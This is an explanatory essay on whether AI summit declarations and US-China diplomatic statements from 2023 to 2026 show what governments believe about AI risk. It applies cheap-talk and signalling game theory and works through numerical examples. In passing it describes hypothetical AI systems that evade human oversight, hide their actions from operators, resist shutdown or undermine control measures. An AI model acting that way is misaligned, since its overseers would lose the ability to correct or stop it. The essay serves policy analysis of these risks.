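# AI summit declarations and diplomatic statements as evidence of what governments believe about AI risk

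## What are these texts, and who writes them?

Since November 2023, governments have endorsed a series of political texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the first at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More texts followed from summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, from the UN General Assembly, and from meetings between American and Chinese presidents. None of them creates a legal duty. If a government signs a warning that AI could be catastrophic, what does that show about what it believes?

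Whether a government believes what it signed matters most to its rivals. Suppose two countries are racing to build a more capable AI system, and one is thinking of holding back until its engineers can test its system properly. Holding back makes sense if the other country shares its fear, because then both have a reason to slow down. If the other country signed out of politeness and presses on, the country that holds back loses the race. Signing requires almost no sacrifice, so a declaration is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that is just as easy to make whether or not it is true.

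### What a government could be afraid of

A government's risk belief is how likely and how serious the people who decide its policy think a given AI harm is. These are separate judgments, since a cabinet may think that an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely but would be disastrous, and that AI-written propaganda is certain but tolerable. The people who decide policy may also not be the ones who write the text. For example, a science ministry that has studied AI for years can draft a warning that the head of government has considered only briefly.

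The phrase "a given AI harm" is needed because political texts tend to put several different harms in one sentence. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot stop or correct. An accident is an unintended failure, such as diagnostic software misreading a scan, and people can switch the system off and repair it. Social harms build up from the wide use of systems that may be working as designed, as when automation removes jobs or easily made fakes reduce trust in the news.

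Scientists define loss of control in slightly different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition used the looser phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering methods to AI, presents that phrase alongside the definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The EU definition is wider still, covering the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It would include a company's inability to reliably shut down its own model, even if the model had never resisted anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research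 Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between people passively ceding control to AI systems and AI systems actively undermining control measures in pursuit of their own goals, a distinction that diplomats rarely make.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely any of this is, and it treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. A minister's uncertainty about it is therefore consistent with the state of expert opinion.

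Even the experts' categories combine risks that a reader of diplomatic texts would want to separate. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the think tank IISD, summarises the same scientific assessment under three headings, and the one for malfunctions covers both everyday unreliability and possible loss of control. The Bletchley governments went further and put misuse and control in one sentence: "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". A government can sincerely endorse that sentence while worrying only about hackers or only about losing control of AI.

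"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bletchley definition is similar but also includes narrower systems with dangerous abilities, and it is tied to "today's most advanced models". The models that count as frontier therefore change over time, and those that alarmed delegates in 2023 are now well behind the most capable ones.

### How each kind of text comes about

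A declaration is a political text that several governments endorse and that creates no legal duty. Most of the well-known ones come from summits, where the host government leads the drafting. Its officials circulate a draft weeks ahead, the invited governments send back changes, and negotiators go through the result line by line, putting square brackets around disputed wording. They have to settle these disputes before the leaders arrive. The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day of the summit, so the two days of discussion cannot have shaped it much. The text ends with a list of "the countries represented", and there was no treaty-style signing ceremony. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

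The list of countries endorsing a declaration can depend on whether leaders or ministers endorse it. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced one text from each group. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, lists ten countries and the EU as endorsing the leaders' text. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and China endorsed neither text.

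Some declarations are issued outside summits. In September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with the leaders of Norway and Finland first on the list of names. The appeal began with 20 countries and the European Commission and stayed open to others. Most signatories are heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the following day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

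The text issued in Paris on 9 November 2026 has two titles. The Élysée, the French president's office, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The list of signatories stayed open, and published versions differ. The Dutch page lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) relays a Canadian announcement that lists six governments, ten companies and four non-governmental organisations. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list. Companies do not usually sign diplomatic texts, and this one has separate paragraphs for them to accept, on matters such as disclosing what their models can do and keeping the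 means to shut them down.

A UN General Assembly resolution starts with a sponsor, a state or group of states that writes the first draft. Diplomats at the UN missions in New York then negotiate the text in informal meetings open to all 193 members, following instructions from their governments. Other states can co-sponsor it. If no member asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the resolution without one, which is called consensus adoption. This leaves no list of signatures, and a member's silence counts as assent, though a state that went along with reservations can put them on record in an explanation of vote. Such resolutions make recommendations to governments but do not bind them.

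In a jointly agreed statement, two governments publish the same text, which officials usually settle before the leaders meet. On AI, the United States and China have instead published separate documents in which some sentences match. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents as item seven and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta as item eight.

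The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), makes the same two promises almost word for word, but it uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", a name Donald Trump prefers, in place of "AI". ChinaTechNews printed the two passages together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). One says the next exchange will happen "by" November 2026, and the other says "in" November. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's list does not contain it.

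That claim about terminology is a readout, one government's published account of a meeting with another. The other government does not approve it and often publishes a rival one. Each government chooses what to put first and what to leave out. Readouts can also be spoken. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Outsiders have no agreed text to check a remark in a television interview against.

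### Which officials hold the pen

Ministries of science or digital affairs write most of the summit texts. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote the Bletchley text with two personal representatives of the prime minister, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black. The hosts of the Seoul ministers' meeting, Lee Jong-ho of South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and Michelle Donelan of the British department, presented its statement together, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ran the New Delhi summit. Foreign ministries take the lead at the UN and in two-country talks, and they check other ministries' drafts for wording that might cause trouble in other negotiations.

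The American and Chinese arrangements are messier. At the two countries' first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department met a delegation led by a Chinese Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite the stalling of that meeting in arguing that each side should pair senior officials with technical experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a body with both the technical ability to evaluate models and authority over national security. By then the presidents had agreed in Beijing, in May 2026, to open a dialogue between the two governments, as Tsinghua University's CISS, a research centre on security, noted in *Development,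 Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

### What consensus does to the wording

Drafting by consensus lets every participant veto any phrase. In a hypothetical negotiation among three governments, one wants to write that advanced AI will probably escape human control, another is worried about terrorists using chatbots, and a third wants to discuss economic growth and avoid the subject of danger. The third government strikes "probably". The second won't endorse a prediction about escape but accepts a general reference to harm. They settle on some version of the Bletchley phrase, a potential for harm "either deliberate or unintentional", which all three can sign but which omits the first government's stronger claim about losing control.

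The reluctant party can also insist on additions. A text about catastrophic risk has passages on the digital divide, sustainable development and a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation because some governments wanted those passages more than they wanted the warning.

The same process produces hedges. "May", "could" and "potential" let governments that doubt the risk sign alongside those that believe in it, since almost nobody thinks the chance of serious harm is exactly zero. But a government writing alone would pick the same words if it had read the scientific assessments and found the experts divided. Other hedges limit what a signatory has to do. The word "appropriate" appears nine times in the Bletchley Declaration, where the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which leaves each of them to judge when to act. In the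 Paris text of November 2026, the developers' promise to support outside evaluation of their models uses the word twice in one sentence.

A host that wants sharper language can invite fewer governments or let unwilling ones stay away. *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, in Arab News, treats the contrast between the 2025 Paris and 2026 New Delhi summits as a sign of a widening split over shared rules. The two summits did differ considerably in who was willing to sign, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris text.

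### The main texts from November 2023 to November 2026

In the last column, "in other words" means the governments described the danger, or demanded human control, without using the phrase "loss of control".

| Date | Text | Signatories | Is loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | In other words: "issues of control" |
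| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, proposed by the US | None; consensus adoption | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU; not China | In other words: models able to evade human oversight |
| 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, proposed by China | None; consensus adoption | No |
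| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, separate readouts | US and China | No; human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris 2025 statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India; not the US or UK | No |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, on a scientific panel and a global dialogue | None; consensus adoption | No |
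| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | No |
| May 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing | US and China | Not in the announced outcome, an agreement to start talks on AI |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; not the US or China | In other words: AI to stay under human "direction, oversight and control" |
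| 25–26 September 2026 | Outcomes of Xi's state visit to Washington, separate lists | US and China | No; "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris 2026 declaration on AI safety and security | Nine governments and nine companies; not the US or China | Yes |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent's account of the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | None; the American side's account | No; humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI |

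## When can a statement that costs little show what its author believes?

A statement that is as easy to make when false as when true can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved this in *Strategic Information Transmission*, using a model with two players. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and chooses a message. The receiver reads it and takes an action that matters to both of them. The message, true or false, affects the players only through that action.

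### Two governments and one number

Crawford and Sobel completely solved one case that fits two governments talking about AI. Let the danger of frontier AI be a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as anybody fears). Government A has studied the matter and settled on a number. Government B hasn't, and thinks every number equally likely. B has to decide how tightly to restrain its own AI developers, also from 0 to 1, and wants the restraint to match the danger. A wants B's restraint to exceed the danger by a small amount b, called the bias, because a slower B is a weaker competitor. If the danger is 0.5 and b is 0.1, B wants a restraint of 0.5 and A wants B to choose 0.6. Each government's loss is the square of the gap between the restraint it wants and the one B chooses, so a large gap is much worse than a small one. Both governments know b.

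A cannot credibly report an exact number, because if B took it at face value, A would add 0.1 to it. B would expect this and subtract 0.1, so A would add 0.2, and so on without end. But Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a message does not have to be precise, so A's statements can still be informative.

Suppose instead that B listens for only two messages, "low" and "high". B takes "low" to mean a danger below 0.3 and "high" to mean one from 0.3 to 1, and restrains at the middle of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. Now A can exaggerate only by a lot. If A thinks the danger is 0.2, it wants B to restrain at 0.3. Saying "low" would lead B to restrain by 0.15 too little and saying "high" by 0.35 too much, so A truthfully says "low". If A thinks the danger is 0.35, it wants B to restrain at 0.45. "High" gets B closer to that, so A again tells the truth.

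The line has to fall at 0.3 because a government exactly on the line must have no preference between the two messages. Its ideal response is 0.4, midway between B's two responses, 0.15 and 0.65. If the line were at 0.5, B's responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. A government at 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would falsely say "high". B would notice and stop interpreting the messages that way.

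A third message isn't possible at this bias. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates the rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times b. When b is 0.1, each range must be 0.4 longer than the last, and three ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. Two ranges fit, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The table below applies the same rule to other values of b.

| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Danger levels at which the message changes |
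|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

Even two crude messages help B. With no message, B restrains at 0.5 and its average loss is 0.083. When A can say "low" or "high", B's average loss falls to 0.031, a cut of nearly two thirds, even though A is biased and faces no penalty for lying.

Once b reaches 0.25, the "low" range has shrunk to nothing. Suppose b is 0.3 and A thinks AI is harmless. A would like B to restrain at 0.3. B would restrain at 0 if it learned the truth and at 0.5 if it learned nothing, and 0.5 is closer to what A wants. So even a government that sees no danger prefers that B learn nothing, and it sends whatever message the frightened governments send. This is called pooling. Sincere and insincere governments send the same message, so B learns nothing from it.

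The ranges also differ in width. At a bias of 0.1, "low" places the danger within a band 0.3 wide, while "high" places it within a band 0.7 wide. A government that would profit from its rival's caution therefore reveals more when it says that AI is fairly safe than when it says that AI is dangerous. The opposite is true of a government with AI products to sell, because it wants foreign buyers and regulators to relax. Some governments have both biases, because they have rivals to slow down and customers to reassure.

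The model fits real governments only loosely. Nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so A can at most report its opinion, though that opinion is what an observer of risk beliefs wants to learn. The assumption that B knows b is less realistic. Governments guess at each other's motives, and a listener that overestimates the speaker's bias will dismiss informative messages.

### "Why would she want me to think that?"

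Farrell and Rabin explain the same logic through a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a hiring firm that doesn't. The firm has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. In one version, Sally would be bored or miserable in the wrong job, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. In the other, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

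The two versions differ in whether Sally wants the firm to believe a thing only when it is true. Farrell and Rabin call a message with that property self-signalling. Sobel (2007), in lecture slides also titled *Cheap Talk*, gives the general requirement that senders who know different things must want different responses. This is a problem for summit declarations. If signing brings every government the same friendly coverage and the same invitation to the next summit, governments that fear AI and those that don't are all in Sally's second situation.

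Even when speaker and listener share interests, a statement may convey nothing. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker may as well talk nonsense, which in turn justifies the listener. Game theorists call this the babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin concede that it always exists in games of this kind and that the usual definition of rationality doesn't rule it out, but they think it absurd as a description of people who share a language. Such people start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask whether a speaker who didn't believe them would also have wanted others to believe them. An observer of AI diplomacy can ask the same about a government's statement.

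A statement about plans must also be self-committing, meaning that the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the difference between the two tests with a stag hunt, whose payoffs can easily be applied to an AI race. Suppose two governments each get 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. "We will hold back" is self-committing here, because a government that expects the other to hold back gets 9 by doing the same and 8 by racing. It isn't self-signalling, because a government that has already decided to race would also like the other to hold back, which would raise its own payoff from 7 to 8.

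In the prisoner's dilemma, the same sentence fails both tests. Each side gets 7 if both work and 6 if both slack. If only one works, it gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each side does better by slacking whatever the other does, so a promise to work isn't credible.

Which of these games a government thinks it is playing depends on what it believes about AI risk. If it fears that a race could end with AI systems nobody can control, joint restraint is its best outcome and it is in a stag hunt. If it thinks that fear is overblown, winning the race is its best outcome and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that says "we take loss of control seriously" is therefore claiming to be the first kind, with which restraint can work, but both kinds would like others to believe this about them.

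The economist Robert Aumann concluded that talk is useless even in the stag hunt, because the message isn't self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that in practice talk would do a good deal to help the two hunters cooperate. They base this on their judgement of how people behave and don't prove it.

### What a cost adds

If words alone don't distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones, a costly commitment might. Suppose a clause would admit foreign inspectors to a country's AI laboratories. Any government that accepts it loses 5 units in exposed secrets and gains 3 in goodwill. A government that fears losing control of AI gains another 4, because the inspectors will visit its rivals too. That government comes out 2 ahead and accepts, while a government without that fear would lose 2 and refuses. Acceptance is therefore a costly signal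 that a government fears losing control of AI.

Accepting a text is evidence of belief only if the cost falls in a middle range relative to the goodwill it earns. If the goodwill rises to 6, with everything else unchanged, both governments accept, and an observer learns nothing from their acceptance. If the goodwill stays at 3 and the cost rises to 8, both refuse, and an observer can't tell the frightened government from the other.

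The costs of a signal can also come at different times. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, for instance mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by making a public commitment that will be punished later, usually by voters at home, if the leader doesn't keep it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

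Money that a government spends on a state AI testing laboratory is a sunk cost. A head of government who tells parliament that no company will train a model above some threshold without a safety case has tied hands, provided that parliament remembers the promise. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of gaining credibility by limiting one's own options to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, when it concerned American threats to go to war. A summit communiqué ties a government's hands only loosely, because few voters watch whether ministers follow up on it, and wording such as "as appropriate" weakens the commitment further.

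Robert Jervis had drawn a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He defined a signal as a statement or act whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, so a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest government. An index is behaviour that observers take to be tied to what a government actually intends or can do, and so hard to fake. A signature on a declaration is a signal, while the way a defence ministry builds AI into its command systems would be an index if outsiders could see it. But governments sometimes stage indices, because they know others look for them.

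### Warnings that are free and still risky

Diplomats would hardly talk to each other so constantly if statements that are easy to make carried no information. One explanation for why such statements can be informative is that lying can hurt a state later. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) treats diplomacy as cheap talk that continues indefinitely, with states facing different disputes over time. A state caught bluffing has more trouble being believed in the next dispute and is less likely to get what it wants. An honest state stays credible for when something important comes up, which can be worth more than one successful bluff.

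How well Sartori's mechanism works for AI statements depends on whether a government can be caught being insincere. When a state threatens to fight over an island, the other side can test the threat within weeks. A government that writes that AI "may" cause catastrophic harm hasn't given a date or a probability, and no event in the next decade could show that it was insincere. The mechanism works better for promises that outsiders can verify, such as publishing test results by a certain month.

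Scholars also disagree about whether states keep reputations at all. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) tested statistically when disputes start, rather than how leaders reason during a crisis, and found a close connection between a state's past actions and later disputes. That is a reputation for how a state acts under pressure, which is different from a reputation for honest communiqués.

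A statement can also be credible because the listener might react badly to it. In most older models of crises, a threatened state could only give way or stand firm. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, also let it look for new allies, build up its forces or strike first. A hostile statement is then risky even if it takes no resources to make, because the reaction may leave the speaker worse off. A state that cares little about the issue won't take that risk, so making the statement is evidence that the speaker cares. The same holds for AI. If one power tells another that the other's most advanced models threaten everybody, the listener might slow down, but it might also hide its programme or speed it up. A government that says this anyway probably isn't just being polite. A declaration that names no country provokes nobody, so it lacks this kind of credibility.

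Trager's model also implies that silence doesn't always mean indifference. Determined states sometimes don't state their intentions, even though they could and doing so would avoid a war. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who knows which of two tasks needs doing but keeps quiet because her salary will drop once she tells. A government whose engineers have lost confidence in their own controls has similar reasons to say nothing.

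Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* lists several ways in which talk that carries no direct penalty can still shift beliefs. One, from work by Shuhei Kurizaki, is that states make threats in private to avoid inflaming the public of the country they are threatening. Published statements will miss these threats. Trager's book *Diplomacy* adds other ways, including the scope of a demand and the risk of a breach in relations. A state that demands everything gives up the chance of settling for half, so a sweeping demand can show how much the state cares. The book's evidence comes largely from the confidential papers of the British Foreign Office between 1855 and July 1914, and the reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable 11 16*, a set of scholarly reviews, unanimously praised the research. The archive records what diplomats concluded from each other's words, which makes it good evidence that talk changes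 minds, but a summit text with dozens of signatories is rather different from an ambassador's warning.

How much a statement reveals also depends on the number of speakers and listeners. One result covered in a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, is that a receiver with two or more informed senders can sometimes learn everything even though each sender is biased. Roughly, the receiver compares their messages and, when they disagree, responds in a way that is bad for both senders. A joint declaration removes this advantage, because twenty-eight governments that might have sent separate reports agree on one, and the reader can no longer compare them. Separate American and Chinese accounts of the same meeting still allow some comparison, although officials on each side usually know what the other will publish.

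Addressing several audiences at once can make a speaker more or less candid. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, whose model Blume and colleagues describe, compared a speaker who addresses two audiences privately with one who must tell both the same thing. A government might want to overstate the danger of AI to a rival and understate it to investors. In private it can mislead both. In public, any exaggeration that slows the rival also frightens the investors, so the two incentives may cancel out and leave the truth as its best option. But a government might also be frank with an ally in private and say little when a rival is in the room. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives an example in which one added witness raises the speaker's effective bias, which can reduce the number of distinct messages the speaker can credibly send.

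### The sceptic and the reply

Sceptics have strong reasons to doubt that AI declarations show what governments believe. Rival governments each gain if the other is frightened of AI, whatever they believe themselves. Nobody can prove a signatory wrong for saying that something "may" happen. Consensus drafting favours wording that believers and doubters can both sign, so a signature doesn't distinguish between them, which game theorists call pooling. And if everyone expects summits to produce solemn statements, it is rational to treat those statements as noise.

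A government that fears loss of control believes an uncontrolled system would harm it wherever the system was built, so it shares with its rival an interest in the rival being careful. The conflict between them, b in Crawford and Sobel's model, may well be positive but below 0.25. Exaggeration can also hurt the government that does it, since a rival who concludes that AI is overwhelmingly powerful may try to build it first. Farrell and Rabin make the general point that cheap talk doesn't affect payoffs directly, but people respond to it, and a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker.

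Experiments give the reply some support. Blume and colleagues report persistent over-communication in laboratory experiments, meaning that people transmit more information than the theory allows for. Farrell and Rabin had also noticed that people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory suggests. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, which tested the Crawford and Sobel model, found that messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart, as predicted. Governments' statements probably also become less informative as their preferences diverge. I would not count on governments to show the extra honesty, since the people in these experiments play for small sums and foreign ministries employ staff to weigh the consequences of their wording.

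Negotiators spend weeks on the wording of declarations, which suggests that the words matter to governments. A sceptic can answer that they are guarding against a phrase being used in a later trade or arms negotiation, and that is often true. But the clauses a government fights for or strikes out still vary with what it wants, so they give an observer some evidence. On the whole, the sceptic seems right that a signature alone shows little, but wrong about the contested clauses.

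### How far one signature should move an estimate

The invented numbers below illustrate the difference. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the people who decide a government's policy seriously fear loss of control.

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that a given government has this fear. Out of 200 such governments, 60 would be fearful and 140 would not. A summit offers them all a mild declaration. Fearful governments sign 95% of the time, giving 57 signatures. The others sign 85% of the time, to please the host or appear in the photograph, giving 119. Of the 176 signatories, 57 are fearful, so a signature raises the observer's estimate from 30% to about 32%. The likelihood ratio of a signature is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or roughly 1.1.

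Only 24 governments refuse, 3 of them fearful and 21 not, so a refusal lowers the estimated probability that a government is fearful to 3 in 24, about 0.13. A refusal is much stronger evidence than a signature because it is much rarer and because, on these numbers, governments that are not fearful are three times as likely to refuse as fearful ones.

The same 200 governments are now asked to accept a demanding clause, such as the inspections above. Forty per cent of the fearful governments accept it, and 10 per cent of the others do. That makes 24 fearful governments and 14 unafraid ones, so the estimated probability that a government that accepts is fearful rises to 24 in 38, or about 0.63. The likelihood ratio is 4. Most fearful governments still refuse the clause, so a refusal lowers the estimate only to 0.22.

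| What the government does | Fearful governments that do it | Other governments that do it | Estimate moves from 0.30 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the mild text | 95% | 85% | 0.32 |
| Refuses the mild text | 5% | 15% | 0.13 |
| Accepts the demanding clause | 40% | 10% | 0.63 |
| Refuses the demanding clause | 60% | 90% | 0.22 |

The two rows on refusal assume that governments refuse mainly because they lack the fear. That is a large assumption, since a government may also refuse because it dislikes the host, objects to an unrelated paragraph on trade, or finds the text too weak. If fearful governments refused the mild text 15% of the time, as often as the others, an observer would learn nothing from a refusal. If they refused 20% of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate to 0.36. An observer therefore has to know why a government refused to know whether to raise or lower the estimate.

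Repeated signatures provide less evidence than they seem to, because a government that signed the first declaration usually signs the next out of habit. A signature that follows automatically from an earlier one adds almost nothing. Five mild declarations would raise the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.43 if each were independent evidence.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An observer who began at 10% would move only to 31% after seeing a government accept the demanding clause. Two people can therefore read the same text correctly and still disagree about what the government believes, though they should agree on whether the text makes that belief more or less likely.

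### Five checks on a declaration

Nobody can measure these probabilities for real governments, but readers can look for features of a statement and its context that would make it much more likely to come from a government that believes it than from one going along with others. Readers can check five of these features in public sources.

1. How specific is the wording? "Potential for harm" is true whether the danger is 0.01 or 0.9. A sentence that describes AI systems resisting shutdown is harder to sign by accident. Strong adjectives deserve less weight than they invite. Blume and colleagues describe a model in which lying carries a cost that grows with the size of the lie, and the result there is "language inflation": everybody overstates, listeners who know the habit mark the words down, and naive listeners end up misled. One way to mark them down is to compare the text with what the same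 government says about pandemics or climate change.

2. What would it cost to keep the promise? A commitment to spend money, disclose test results or admit inspectors gives the insincere a reason to stay out. "Continue the dialogue" doesn't. The cost has to be one that a believer would pay, so a very demanding text that almost everybody rejects may say little about any one of them. It also has to be a cost that somebody will actually impose, and whether signatories of older declarations kept their word is a matter for the historical record.

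3. Who declined, and on what grounds? If every invited government signs, there is no contrast to learn from. A refusal creates one, as the American and British refusals in Paris in 2025 did, but the stated reasons and the likely unstated ones both need examining before it counts as evidence about fear.

4. Does the government say the same at home? A minister who warns foreign colleagues about loss of control and then tells domestic investors that the worry is science fiction has two messages for two audiences, and at least one of them is for effect. Repeating the warning in a parliament, a budget or a military doctrine means accepting that voters and companies will react to it, and an insincere government has less reason to do that.

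5. Does the wording change when the evidence does? A message can carry information only if it would have been different had the sender known something different. If a government uses the same paragraph before and after a serious AI incident, that paragraph may be boilerplate. It may also be an honest message in a coarse code: at a bias of 0.1, a government whose estimate of the danger climbs from 0.4 to 0.9 goes on saying "high". So a change in wording that follows new evidence counts for more than the absence of one, provided that nothing else changed at the same time, such as the party in power.

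## What did governments say about losing control of AI at Bletchley and Seoul?

Almost everything that 28 countries and the EU jointly said in November 2023 about losing control of AI is in one paragraph of the ten-paragraph Bletchley Declaration. It is the only paragraph about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. The three before it cover AI's benefits and everyday problems such as bias and privacy, and the six after it are mostly about cooperation.

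### The fourth paragraph, sentence by sentence

After defining frontier AI, the governments named two sources of risk, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intended. The clause covers both a future system that hides its actions from its operators and a customer-service program that misreads an instruction and refunds the wrong person. An official could sign it with only the second kind of problem in mind.

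In the next sentence, the governments attribute these problems partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", with no "may" or "potential" to qualify the claim. The United States, China and the other countries where companies build the leading models all agreed that nobody fully understands what those models can do. This is the firmest thing they asserted about frontier AI, and few researchers would have disputed it.

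The governments at Bletchley were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The familiar danger in all three is deliberate misuse by people. The declaration does not list areas where the AI system itself is more likely to cause harm, such as AI that carries out AI research. It also does not mention military AI.

The Bletchley Declaration then warns of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". The word "unintentional" matters for loss of control because the signatories accepted that a catastrophe might happen without anybody wanting one. But it also covers other accidents, such as a failure in the software that runs a power grid.

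The paragraph ends by calling "deepening our understanding" of the risks especially urgent. The governments did not agree that it was urgent to slow AI development. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, likewise praised the AI powers for agreeing on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI".

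### The stronger language that nobody signed

The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "takeover". It also does not use "loss of control", although the British organisers gave that name to one of the discussions on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises what participants said.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the session. According to the summary, participants thought that the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed when they had to plan over time. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they found too little evidence to rule out that a future model could pose an existential threat, and they suggested that governments might restrict some frontier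 development or even pause it. The declaration doesn't mention an existential threat or these measures, which would cost AI companies a great deal.

The summary is weak evidence of what governments believed, though. Company executives, academics and campaigners joined officials in the summit's discussions, and the British government, which published the summaries as chair, said they were not its policy. People also used the word "existential" freely that day, though more carefully in Teo's session. The summary of a session on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, describes the social risks of existing AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

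The declaration predates these discussions, so its omission of extinction was not a response to them. British officials knew the phrase "loss of control", since they put it on the programme. They may have doubted that all 28 countries would accept it in the declaration, proposed it without success, or preferred the gentler wording. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the drafts.

### What the signatories undertook to do

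The governments used "recognise", "note" or "affirm" when they described dangers, and mostly "resolve" when they made promises. They resolved to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and keep up a global dialogue. A government could do all of this without slowing the development of any model. It wouldn't have to write strict rules either, because the passage on policy refers to each country's "respective" policies and adds that approaches may differ.

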